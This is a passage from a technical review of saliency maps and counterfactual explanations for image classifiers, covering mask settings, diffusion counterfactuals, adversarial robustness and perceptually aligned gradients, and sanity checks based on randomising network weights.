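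To check their masks, Fong and Vedaldi smoothed them further, turned them into all-or-nothing regions and used them to edit 5,000 images. The class probability fell quickly whether they filled the regions with blur, noise or a flat colour. A delicate pattern would probably not have survived these changes, so the masks mostly covered regions that mattered to GoogLeNet's classification. One mask for "chocolate sauce" covered a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Hiding the spoon by hand did lower the score more than hiding the jar, perhaps because the training photographs of chocolate sauce contained more spoons than jars.

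Researchers disagree about whether artefacts are errors. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) treats them as hardly relevant to saliency, because they need not involve the features that led to the original classification. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) says an artefact may be relevant to how the network decides, but found that smooth, coarse masks did better on soundness, a test of whether a method could justify wrong labels as easily as right ones. Much of the disagreement goes away once the question is clear, because an artefact is good evidence of what could break a classifier but poor evidence of what it used in a particular photograph.

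Strong restrictions also cause problems. In one example from *Ablation Path Saliency*, strong smoothing concentrated all the importance in a single spot in a corner of the image. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (2022) describes the masks from a later version of Fong and Vedaldi's method as extremely smooth because of the constraints on them. The outline of such a mask gives little information about the exact shape of what the classifier used.

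### Settings that change the answer

In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) tested how much optimised masks depend on settings that users choose more or less arbitrarily. They used 1,735 ImageNet photographs and both ordinary and robust versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50.

They first changed the blur radius from its default of 10 to either 5 or 30. As the radius grew, the maps for the ordinary ResNet became noisier and sparser, while those for the robust one became smoother and more localised. The apparent contrast between the two networks therefore depends on the radius.

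The number of steps also mattered. Bansal and colleagues compared maps after 10, 150 and 450 steps with the map after the default 300. The robust networks' searches converged within about ten steps, but the ordinary networks' maps kept changing. The robust networks' maps were 1.4 times as consistent as the ordinary networks' by SSIM, the measure of visual similarity. Someone who stopped both searches after ten steps would compare a nearly finished map with an unfinished one, and might conclude that the networks rely on different regions, though a longer search could reverse that conclusion.

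A third test changed only the random starting mask. The maps for robust networks were 1.22 times as consistent as those for ordinary networks, averaged over three measures of similarity. Fong and Vedaldi avoid this randomness by starting from a fixed circle, but Bansal and colleagues point out that this biases the search towards one kind of explanation.

Average accuracy can hide these differences. When Bansal and colleagues averaged an accuracy score over all the photographs, changing the number of steps moved the average 74 times as much as changing the random start did. But a new start can improve some maps and worsen others while leaving the average almost the same.

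Later methods remove some of the arbitrary choices. Sarpong and Commey explain that extremal perturbations fix the area of the mask in advance, so the user no longer has to choose a weight for the size penalty. But the user must still choose the area, and *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) notes that separate searches for different areas can select different regions. Its method uses a small network to generate the mask, and different starting weights sometimes gave plausible masks that did not overlap.

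Two masks that don't overlap can both be right. If a photograph shows two dogs and either one is enough for the label "dog", a search for the smallest region that preserves the label can return either dog. Forcing the search to return the same region every time may then hide a valid answer. *Extremal Contours* (2025) allows only one compact region, and searches from nine starting points all settled on the same object. That is reassuring about the optimiser, but a single connected region cannot cover two separate dogs without including what lies between them.

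The way an image is hidden can also produce much of the classifier's response. In *DECAF* (2026), Lei You took pairs of images with the same object on different backgrounds and compared the classifier's scores as each pair was gradually revealed. Changing only the method of revealing them raised the total difference in scores by nearly 80%. Differences that agreed with the final result barely changed, but those in pairs whose complete images scored almost the same grew more than fourfold. A strong reaction to a partly hidden image may therefore be weak evidence of how the classifier treats the complete one.

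### Why the smallest change explains so little

A counterfactual explanation is easy to understand when each input means something by itself. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (Elliott, Law and Russell, 2019) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have approved it at £45,000. For images, searching for a small change that would alter the decision usually returns an adversarial example.

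The earlier linear score, with 150,528 weights of 0.01 or −0.01, shows why. Suppose this score is the lead of the class "bird" over another class, and the lead is 5.9. The smallest change that removes the lead, by Euclidean distance, shifts every value by one brightness step and has a size of 1.5. If the bird covers 50 by 50 pixels, changing only the bird requires a shift of about 20 steps in each of its 7,500 values and has a size of 6.8. This visible change is 4.5 times as large as the smallest one, so a search for the smallest change will not return it.

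Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, conclude that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ only in what the change means. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, sees formal differences in how each relates to the true label and how strictly each requires the change to be small. An adversarial example has to make the classifier wrong, but a counterfactual doesn't, because it may really turn a 3 into an 8.

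*EMAP* (Chapman-Rounds, Pazos and colleagues, 2019) defends the smallest adversarial change as an explanation because it points to the nearest decision boundary. On a dataset with only two features, the method gave nearly the same explanations as LIME. But thousands of tiny effects cannot add up when there are only two features, so this success does not carry over to photographs.

### Penalising changes inside the network

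Elliott and colleagues kept the adversarial search but made it avoid changes that disturb the network's inner layers. They minimised

$$\big(M(x') - T\big)^2 + \lambda' \sum_l \lVert C^{(l)}(x') - C^{(l)}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert x' - x \rVert^2$$

Here *M* is the original class's score minus the highest score of any other class, and *T* is a negative target, so the first term pushes the image into another class. *C*<sup>(l)</sup> gives the activations in layer *l*. The middle term is a perceptual distance, much like the content loss in style transfer, and the last is the ordinary pixel-by-pixel distance.

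Elliott and colleagues set λ′ to 10,000 and λ to 1. A change of size 1 that moves the activations by 1 then gets a penalty of 10,001, while a change of the same size that moves them by only 0.01 gets a penalty of 2. The penalty therefore rules out many attacks that work by growing larger from layer to layer.

They turned each change into a saliency map by squaring its size at each pixel and blurring the result, then tested the maps with a VGG-19 on 2,000 ImageNet images. With the perceptual penalty, a box drawn around the map's main region missed the object in 43% of images, compared with 46% without it. In a test on another set of photographs, the map's most important point fell on the object 85.1% of the time with the penalty and 81.2% without. The best competing method reached 88.0%.

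These gains are modest, and the scores measure agreement with people about where the object is, so a map that correctly revealed a classifier's reliance on the background would score badly. The penalty moved the changes towards the object, but they remained invisible. The result can therefore suggest where the classifier is sensitive, but not which visible feature would change its decision.

### Searching with a diffusion model

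A diffusion model can make the change visible. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2024) searches over the inputs of Stable Diffusion instead of the pixels. It uses a version of the sampling process that adds no randomness after the starting noise, so the noise and the text instructions determine the finished picture. The search can then send the classifier's gradient back through the whole process and adjust both.

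To turn a dog into a cat, the method first finds noise and instructions that reproduce the photograph. It then replaces "dog" with "cat" in an automatically generated caption and generates a first edit. Finally, the search raises the probability of "cat" while penalising changes outside the dog's outline, which a separate segmentation network provides.

In a user study, people compared the new images with those from an earlier diffusion method that needs help from a robust classifier. They rated 76.0% of the new images as realistic, compared with 40.4% of the earlier ones, and saw meaningful features of the target class in 81.3% of the new images and 63.7% of the earlier ones. They preferred the new image in 59.5% of cases and the earlier one in 18.1%.

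None of these questions tests whether the change explains the classifier. The first edit is made without the classifier, and Augustin and colleagues note that the classifier often gives it low confidence. As in feature visualisation with a diffusion model, the visible cat might therefore matter less to the decision than an invisible texture. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) similarly argues that realistic diffusion counterfactuals often do not match the model's decision logic.

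In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) measured how often diffusion searches still find adversarial examples. They trained a copy of each classifier, from different starting weights, to imitate the original. They then checked whether each counterfactual that changed the original's decision also changed the copy's. The table compares three existing methods (ACE, DiME and FastDiME) with their own (SCE).

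| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 98.0% | 91.0% | 78.0% | 92.6% |
| Blond hair | 80.4% | 64.1% | 52.3% | 97.8% |
| Smiling, with a misleading watermark | 55.9% | 12.4% | 14.8% | 100.0% |
| The same, with a vision transformer | 54.6% | 15.6% | 10.7% | 63.9% |
| Artificial squares | 100.0% | 28.4% | 36.7% | 96.1% |
| Tissue slides | 29.2% | 44.6% | 60.0% | 100.0% |

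ACE's perfect score on the squares means little, because it changed the decision for only 3.4% of those images. In several other tests, most of the counterfactuals worked only on the original classifier, even though a diffusion model had helped to produce them.

SCE follows the gradient of a smoother imitation of the classifier and stops when the original classifier changes its decision. This probably gives it an advantage in the test, which also uses an imitation. An explanation with a high score could still rely on fragile patterns that both networks share. On the squares, removing the diffusion model cut the score from 96.1% to 41.4%. Without the smooth imitation, the search changed only 2% of decisions, so both parts were necessary.

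Stability is harder to judge. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists consistent explanations for similar inputs as one kind of robustness, but neither the DiG-IN user study nor the table above measures it. A fair test would allow for several correct explanations. For one smiling face, SCE found two ways to change the classifier's decision, one with heavy make-up and one with a dark outline around the face. If a tiny change to the photograph made a method switch from one to the other, both explanations could still be true of the classifier.

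### Do restrictions reveal reasons or choose weaknesses?

A restriction chooses which of the classifier's sensitivities people get to see. Suppose a class leads by 6 points, and a visible change *v* and an invisible one *u* each lower the lead by one point per unit. A search that minimises *c*<sub>u</sub>*u*² + *c*<sub>v</sub>*v*² while removing the lead will choose

$$v = \frac{6\, c_u}{c_u + c_v}$$

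If *c*<sub>v</sub> is 100 and *c*<sub>u</sub> is 1, the visible change accounts for only 0.06 of the 6 points. Raising *c*<sub>u</sub> to 100 increases this to 3 points, and raising it to 10,000 increases it to 5.94. The classifier is the same in all three cases, so only the researcher's choice of penalty changes how much of the explanation people can see.

A visible change can still be a real reason, but showing this requires a separate test. Augustin and colleagues ran such a test after searching for images on which CLIP and an ordinary classifier disagreed. Their search produced images of spoons on wooden tables that CLIP labelled "wooden spoon". They then found real photographs of spoons on wooden tables, and CLIP made the same mistake with 94% and 99% confidence. The search had not altered these photographs, so an invisible pattern from it could not have caused the errors.

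Counterfactuals can also be tested by using them to repair the classifier. Those that consist mainly of invisible patterns would give a user little to correct. In the watermark task, Bender and colleagues simulated a user who knew that the watermark was irrelevant and corrected the training data after seeing the counterfactuals. Retraining removed 69.6% of the errors with SCE's counterfactuals, 37.8% with ACE's and 3.0% with DiME's.

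*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes training a mask-making network against a changing pool of classifiers, which makes it harder for the network to exploit any one of them. But the resulting masks mark whatever some classifier might use, so they may be inadequate for explaining a particular one.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that avoids the gradient search. It starts from a dictionary of visual features, strengthens or weakens one feature at a time, and uses a diffusion model to draw the result. It then checks whether the real classifier changes its decision. For a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, the method showed a reliance on railway tracks. The feature was labelled "tracks" in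 the dictionary, but the before-and-after pictures showed that it meant a central view down a receding track, not rails in general. Correcting for this reliance raised the average accuracy across combinations of car type and tracks from 96.4% to 97.2%. Because the method doesn't follow a gradient, it has much less opportunity to build an adversarial pattern, but it can only find reasons that the dictionary contains and the diffusion model can draw.

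## Does a more stable classifier give better pictures and explanations?

Another remedy is to train a new classifier whose scores or gradients change less when the pixels change slightly. Such classifiers give more recognisable pictures and usually steadier saliency maps. But the pictures then reflect the new classifier, which may no longer use some of the patterns that made the original accurate.

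### Training against the worst small change

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to reduce its average error *L* on labelled photographs. Adversarial training, the standard way to make a classifier robust, reduces the error on the worst nearby copy of each photograph instead:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

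Here δ is a change to photograph *x*, which has the label *y*, and ε limits the size of the change. Training runs two nested loops. The inner loop attacks the current network by moving δ along the gradient of the error for a few steps, shrinking δ back to the limit whenever δ grows too large. The outer loop then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered photographs. With seven attack steps, each adjustment takes about eight gradient computations instead of one.

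Suppose a classifier can use two patterns to tell dogs from cats. A visible one, the shape of the ears, typically measures +5 in dogs and −5 in cats, and indicates the right class in 90% of photographs. An invisible one typically measures +1 in dogs and −1 in cats, and is right in 99%. If an attacker can shift each pattern by up to ε = 3, they can reverse the invisible one in a photograph of a dog, from +1 to −2, but can only weaken the visible one from +5 to +2. Ordinary training favours the invisible pattern because it is right more often, but an adversarially trained classifier has to rely on the ears. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs is therefore 90% instead of 99%, and its input gradient points towards something people can see.

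Unlike ordinary training, adversarial training also constrains the input gradient directly. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* points out that the training error depends on this gradient because the inner loop follows it.

### Pictures without an image prior

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, visualised a robust ResNet-50 without any penalty, random transformation or change of coordinates. They had trained it to withstand image changes of up to 3.0 in Euclidean distance, which is about two brightness steps per value if spread evenly over the image. They chose single units in the layer just before the class scores and ran 200 steps of plain gradient ascent, starting from noise or random photographs.

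The robust network's pictures showed recognisable features, such as stripes. Each unit produced the same feature from different starting images, and that feature also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most. The ordinary ResNet-50's pictures often still looked like the starting image or contained patterns that were hard to make out. Random shifts and rotations improved the pictures from an ordinary VGG-16, but those pictures remained much less clear than the robust network's.

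The table shows the cost in accuracy on ImageNet and on Restricted ImageNet, its nine-class version.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy under attack (ε = 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | Ordinary | 98.0% | 4.7% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Adversarial | 92.4% | 81.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 76.1% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 57.9% | 35.2% |

Each of the 200 steps had a length of 1, so the search could go far beyond the distance of 3 that training covered. The training objective doesn't guarantee good behaviour at those distances, but Engstrom and colleagues found that the benefit extends that far. They altered one photograph until its activations matched those of an unrelated photograph. A small change was enough with the ordinary network, but the robust one required a change much larger than 3, and the result looked like the second photograph.

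Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the same idea to generate pictures, fill in missing regions, turn horses into zebras and make sketches look like photographs. In training, they limited changes to the images to a Euclidean distance of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, 3.5 for Restricted ImageNet and 3 for ImageNet. The ImageNet classifier was right only 45% of the time, yet it could guide the search towards realistic images of many classes.

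Each picture began as a random image drawn from a bell-shaped distribution fitted to the photographs of one class, and was then adjusted in 60 steps to raise that class's score. The starting image already has roughly the right colours in the right places, so some of the realism comes from it rather than from the classifier.

The robust classifier's ImageNet pictures did better than those of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, on one standard measure of quality and worse on another. Their Inception Score, which is higher when another classifier labels the images confidently, was 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN. But they were less realistic as measured by FID, scoring 36.0 to BigGAN's 7.4 (lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues explain that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too. So even when a picture looks right to people,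 part of its Inception Score can come from patterns they would not notice.

A robust classifier can also learn the wrong visible feature. Santurkar and colleagues trained one to tell horses from zebras, with a limit on how much any pixel could be changed, and it seemed to associate horses with blue sky. When they used it to turn zebras into horses, the results were not plausible, but they helped explain the classifier by revealing a shortcut it had probably learned from its data.

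### Why do the gradients look meaningful?

There are several explanations, and they make different predictions. One is that people and robust classifiers ignore the same tiny changes, so they rely on similar features. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (Noack, Ahern and colleagues, 2020) attributes this idea to Tsipras and colleagues. If it is right, gradients should become more readable as classifiers become more robust, as long as training uses changes that people also ignore. Accuracy should also fall whenever the patterns that people can't see were useful.

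Another explanation, from Etmann and colleagues, is geometric. For a linear score *w*·*x* that separates two classes at zero, the distance from an image to the boundary is

$$\frac{|w \cdot x|}{\lVert w \rVert} = \lVert x \rVert \, |\cos\theta|$$

where θ is the angle between the image and the gradient *w*. The image is hardest to attack when the two line up, so the gradient of a robust classifier should look like the image itself. Taken literally, this means it should show the background as well as the object.

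Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer a more detailed account. They treat natural images as a thin surface, or manifold, inside the space of all possible images. Movement along the surface turns one natural image into another, while movement off it adds something like static. The gradient splits into two parts at right angles, one along the surface and one off it. A penalty on the gradient's size therefore splits in the same way:

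$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,L + \lambda \lVert \nabla_{\text{on}} f \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \nabla_{\text{off}} f \rVert^2 \,\big]$$

The on-surface part lets the classifier tell the training photographs apart, so shrinking it too far raises the error *L*. Shrinking the off-surface part does not raise *L*, because no training photograph lies off the surface. A moderate penalty should therefore remove mostly static. They proved that, for very small random noise, the off-surface share of the gradient's squared length equals the share of the classifier's squared response that comes from off-surface noise. A classifier that responds little to static must therefore have a gradient that looks like a change between natural images.

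They also separate the signal, such as a bird, from a distractor, such as a background unrelated to the label. The best possible classifier does not need to respond to the distractor, so its gradient should show only the bird.

If this account is right, too much robustness should make gradients worse, because a heavy penalty also shrinks the useful part of the gradient. Srinivas and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 by several robust methods at many strengths. They compared each network's gradients with the direction in which a diffusion model would change the image to make it more typical of its class. As robustness increased, the similarity rose and then fell, and accuracy dropped sharply when the networks became less sensitive to on-surface changes. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, very robust networks also lost accuracy and similarity.

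Another test added the letter "A" to pictures of handwritten digits as a distractor. Compared with an ordinary network, the robust one was much less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit. This favours the signal account over the idea that the gradient simply copies the image.

The weak point is the claim that removing the off-surface part loses nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues showed that many invisible patterns help to classify real photographs, so those patterns must vary along the surface of natural images. Srinivas and colleagues estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them. The autoencoder may discard faint patterns, which would then count as static even if they were useful. The 18-point drop in accuracy on ImageNet also suggests that useful patterns were lost, although the network may have been too small for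 the harder task.

Noack and colleagues tested whether making explanations more readable also makes a classifier more stable. They trained networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 to have small gradients that matched readable maps, and the networks became harder to attack. Target maps smoothed with SmoothGrad helped even more, especially against large changes. But the readable maps came from a network that had already had adversarial training, so they may have carried information about which features are robust. Readable gradients may also make private training data easier to recover. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) links robustness to more leakage of this kind.

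### Cheaper ways to steady a saliency map

A gradient map is unstable when the gradient changes direction quickly, so one can also train for low curvature directly. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, divide curvature by the gradient's length:

$$C(x) = \frac{\lVert \nabla^2 f(x) \rVert}{\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert}$$

Without this division, a network could appear to have low curvature just because its gradients were small. If the image changes by δ, the gradient changes by roughly a fraction ‖δ‖ × *C* of its length.

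They replaced ReLUs with a version of softplus that subtracts log(2)/β. Ordinary softplus adds about this amount to inputs near zero, and the excess accumulates from layer to layer. Each layer learns its own β, and training penalises large values because they make the curve bend sharply. The method also limits how much the other layers can amplify a change. The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs.

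| Training | Average curvature | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack (ε = 0.1) | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 271 | 77.4% | 37.6% | 100 |
| Low curvature | 70 | 77.3% | 39.7% | 160 |
| Penalty on gradient size | 89 | 77.2% | 61.1% | 270 |
| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 25 | 77.3% | 63.4% | 350 |
| Adversarial | 64 | 77.0% | 64.7% | 500 |

Low-curvature training cut curvature by almost three quarters but hardly improved accuracy under attack. Similarly, a linear classifier has a steady gradient but is still easy to fool. Combining low-curvature training with a gradient penalty reduced curvature and improved accuracy under attack, and made gradients about ten times as stable as the ordinary network's under random noise. The study did not search for the change that would disrupt the gradient most. Its attacks were also weak, limited to a fifth of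 the size that Santurkar and colleagues allowed for images of the same dimensions, which may be why adversarial training reduced accuracy so little.

Bhusal and colleagues kept adversarial training and added a block that blurs an early layer's activations *A*:

$$A + \text{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(G_\sigma(A)\big)$$

*G*<sub>σ</sub> is a Gaussian blur, and the convolution mixes the blurred channels. Adding the original *A* preserves detail that the blur would remove. They tested the method on CIFAR-10, on small pictures of clothing (FMNIST) and on Imagenette.

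Maps from the blurred networks were steadier under random noise than those from ordinary or adversarially trained networks. Accuracy on ordinary images fell substantially, though mostly because of the adversarial training. It dropped from 90.9% to 80.8% on CIFAR-10, from 89.9% to 80.3% on clothing and from 96.3% to 66.6% on Imagenette.

They also measured output-side stability, which divides the change in a map by the change in the class scores. Adversarial training made it worse on all three datasets, and the Gaussian blur recovered only part of the loss. However, this ratio can rise even when the map becomes steadier. If adversarial training reduced the change in the map from 0.6 to 0.4 and the change in the scores from 0.3 to 0.1, the ratio would double from 2 to 4. Adversarial training is meant to keep the scores stable, so some of the apparent trade-off may come from dividing by a smaller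 number.

In a study with 65 graduate students, the average rating for "I trust the model's classification" was 2.02 out of 5 with maps from ordinary networks and 3.14 with the clearer maps from the blurred robust ones, even though the robust networks were about 10 percentage points less accurate on the study's two datasets.

Mehrpanah and colleagues got steadier maps just by training with a larger learning rate, which scales each adjustment to the weights. Near the bottom of a valley in the training error with curvature λ, a step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is more than 2, each step overshoots the bottom and lands farther from it than it started, so the weights cannot settle. With a learning rate of 0.1, they can settle only where the curvature is below 20, while a rate of 0.5 lowers this limit to 4. The researchers call this implicit regularisation,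 because the training objective does not explicitly favour low curvature.

This is curvature with respect to the weights, whereas a saliency map depends on curvature with respect to the pixels. Mehrpanah and colleagues proved that lower weight curvature implies lower pixel curvature, but only under assumptions about the network and about training close to convergence. They then compared methods on Imagenette. "Map change" is their measure, from 0 to 2, of how much a small change to the image can alter the map.

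| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 map change | Transformer accuracy | Transformer map change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Explicit gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |

The gradient penalty took about four times as long as ordinary training, while the larger learning rate added no training time. The larger learning rate also raised accuracy by six points, which suggests that the ordinary networks' learning rate was too small. A well-tuned network might have less to gain. The researchers trained every network from scratch on this small dataset and did not test the method on full ImageNet.

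Larger learning rates made the gradient maps of a vision transformer steadier but its attention maps less steady. They lower the entropy of the attention weights, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread, so the weights can become more concentrated and the attention maps can change more. Replacing softmax with a function that does not force the weights to add up to one allowed larger learning rates to make the attention maps steadier too, but this rules out reusing existing trained transformers.

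### Which classifier do the better pictures explain?

Studying a robust classifier can mislead someone who wants to understand an ordinary one already in use. Engstrom and colleagues compared an ordinary ImageNet network that was 76.1% accurate with a robust one that was 57.9% accurate. The ordinary network must have been right, and the robust one wrong, on at least 18.2% of the test photographs. A saliency map from the robust network cannot show why the ordinary one succeeded on those photographs. It may also omit the fragile patterns that the ordinary network relies on, which a safety check would need to find.

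The objection doesn't apply if people use the robust classifier itself, but then they have to accept its lower accuracy. *MAGIC* (2022) uses a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained with a small ε, which remains accurate and can still guide image generation. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses robust networks to measure distances between images, so that the search for a counterfactual favours visible changes. When the classifier being explained is a different network, this distance works like an image prior, and some of what people see may come from the robust network instead of the classifier.

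Robust training also generally protects only against the kind and size of change used in training. A Euclidean limit of 3 covers turning one pixel from black to white, a plainly visible change of size 1.7, but not shifting every value in a 224-by-224 image by eight brightness steps, a change of size about 12. Even within the limit, an attack made the robust ImageNet classifier misclassify many photographs it had otherwise classified correctly. Protection sometimes extends further, as it did for the medical images that Mouton and colleagues degraded with noise and blur, but each new kind of change needs its own test.

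Better pictures are also weak evidence that a classifier recognises images the way people do. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network assigned the image to a class with over 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they found that the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible independent directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class.

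The starting noise already varies in every direction, so the number partly reflects how little the search had to change it. This is troubling because it means the network classifies noise almost anywhere in the space of images as a cat. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones accepted images that varied in fewer directions. But even the most robust networks accepted vast numbers of images that no person would recognise, and only the classes with the fewest directions showed signs of matching human perception.

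### Can an ordinary classifier give readable pictures?

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, got recognisable pictures from ordinary, already trained networks. Their method changes only the backward pass, so the classifier's predictions stay the same. At each ReLU, it lets through a fraction of the gradient that rises smoothly with the unit's input, instead of all or none of it. For inputs of 0.1 and −0.1, the fractions might be 0.57 and 0.43 instead of 1 and 0. A feature that only partly activates the network can still appear in full. They call the resulting direction a soft pullback.

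Following this direction for ten steps added an ostrich's neck, eyes and beak to photographs that contained no ostrich. With the same settings, the plain gradient added mostly noise. The researchers tested ResNet-50, a VGG and a vision transformer on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Replacing gradients with pullbacks gave better results in 46 of 60 comparisons of stability, faithfulness and localisation, and worse results in 7. For ResNet-50's single-step maps, maximum sensitivity to small changes fell from 0.95 to 0.12.

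Robust training is therefore not necessary for readable pictures, since ordinary networks already contain enough information about visible features. But the plain gradients of these networks remain noisy, so this does not contradict the evidence that robust training makes gradients readable. Unlike the gradient, a soft pullback is not the direction in which the score rises fastest. Satkiewicz and colleagues compared ResNet-50's multi-step explanations for two classes and found that those made with pullbacks resembled each other more than those made with gradients (0.21 compared with 0.002). They suggest that the classes share visual features, but the pictures may also be less specific to the chosen class. Softening the backward pass removes fragile patterns from the picture but leaves them in the classifier, where they can still change its decisions.

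## Is an unstable explanation a wrong one?

A saliency map can change completely between two images that look the same and still describe the classifier's gradient correctly at both. Researchers therefore disagree about whether instability is a fault in the explanation or in the classifier. The answer depends partly on what someone wants to learn from the map.

### The case for each side

Ghorbani and colleagues describe a hypothetical doctor who uses a saliency map to decide where to take a biopsy. People often read the tissue marked on such a map as the reason for the diagnosis. If invisible noise moves the mark, the doctor has no good reason to prefer one site to the other. An auditor who suspects that a classifier relies on a hospital's watermark has a similar problem if the map highlights the watermark in one copy of an X-ray and the lungs in another. Someone could mislead the auditor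 by submitting the copy with the more convenient map, and this would be hard to detect because the predicted label would stay the same.

Yet Ghorbani and colleagues also defend the saliency methods they attacked. A gradient map measures how strongly the score responds to tiny changes in one particular image, and the altered copy is a different image. Both maps can be right, as they are when a small change flips the gradient of max(*x*, *y*). In that case the fragility is in the network, and the remedies they suggest, such as coarser pixel values or training that limits the network's nonlinearity, change the network rather than the map. Smoothing only the map would hide this fragility from an engineer who needed to know about it.

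People who disagree about whether an unstable explanation is wrong are answering different questions. A doctor cares less about tiny changes to the pixels than about which tissue led the classifier to label an image "malignant". Sensor noise shouldn't change the explanation if the classifier used the same evidence both times. But a classifier can reach the same label from different evidence, so instability alone can't show whether the explanation method failed or the evidence the classifier used changed.

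### Stable maps can be uninformative

A method that returned the same grey square for every image would be perfectly stable but explain nothing. Real methods can also be stable without being faithful. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest faithfulness score. Integrated gradients and gradient times input were less stable but more faithful.

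To measure faithfulness, they hid random sets of pixels and checked whether the class score fell most when the map had given those pixels high importance. For the digits, each set contained 392 of the 784 pixels. The grey square would fail this test because every set would have the same total importance. However, a digit with half its pixels blacked out at random looks nothing like the training images, which is a weakness of the test.

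### Randomising the classifier's weights

An edge detector is a more misleading example than a grey square. It marks sharp changes in brightness, so its output outlines the object and looks like a plausible explanation, although it doesn't use the classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that some popular saliency maps looked strikingly similar to an edge detector's output. They designed two tests to find methods that depend too little on the classifier.

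One test replaces the classifier's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back until every layer is random. A map that explains what the classifier learned should change a lot. The other test trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a normally trained network.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Grad-CAM weights the channels of the last convolutional layer by their average gradient and adds them into a coarse map. Guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU, failed. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also failed. The maps from these two methods hardly changed even when every weight was random. When the model was trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation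 still marked most of the digit as important.

The outline of a bird was still visible in the integrated gradients and gradient-times-input maps after several blocks of layers had been randomised. But the signs of the attributions had changed, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the randomisation began.

The outline survives because these methods multiply gradients by the image. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1. If the trained network's gradient is (0.5, −0.3, 0.8, −0.2), gradient times input gives (0, 0, 0.8, −0.2). If a random network's gradient is (−0.6, 0.7, −0.4, 0.9), it gives (0, 0, −0.4, 0.9). Both maps highlight the bright pixels, but with opposite signs. Anyone who displays only the size of each entry will miss the sign change.

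### What the randomisation tests can miss

A method can fail the weight test because of the task, even if it does depend on the weights. In a picture of one digit on a black background, the digit is the right place to look, and a random network's activations also follow the digit's outline, so the maps from the trained and random networks may agree.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore built tasks in which they knew what the map should show. They added shapes to images of digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. They also placed two small photographs side by side and trained a network to label the pair by just one of them. On these tasks, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network. These were example maps judged by eye, but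 they are enough to show that guided backpropagation can depend on the weights. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) also concludes that failing the test on one task does not prove a method insensitive to weights in general.

A method can also pass a randomisation test for a bad reason. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that maps of pure noise get almost the best possible score when the maps before and after randomisation are compared using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity. Two unrelated noise patterns have almost no similarity, so a method that produces noise appears to respond strongly to the weights. This may partly explain why the gradients of ReLU networks, which are often noisy, do well on the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests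 that random weights may make gradients noisier, which would exaggerate the change.

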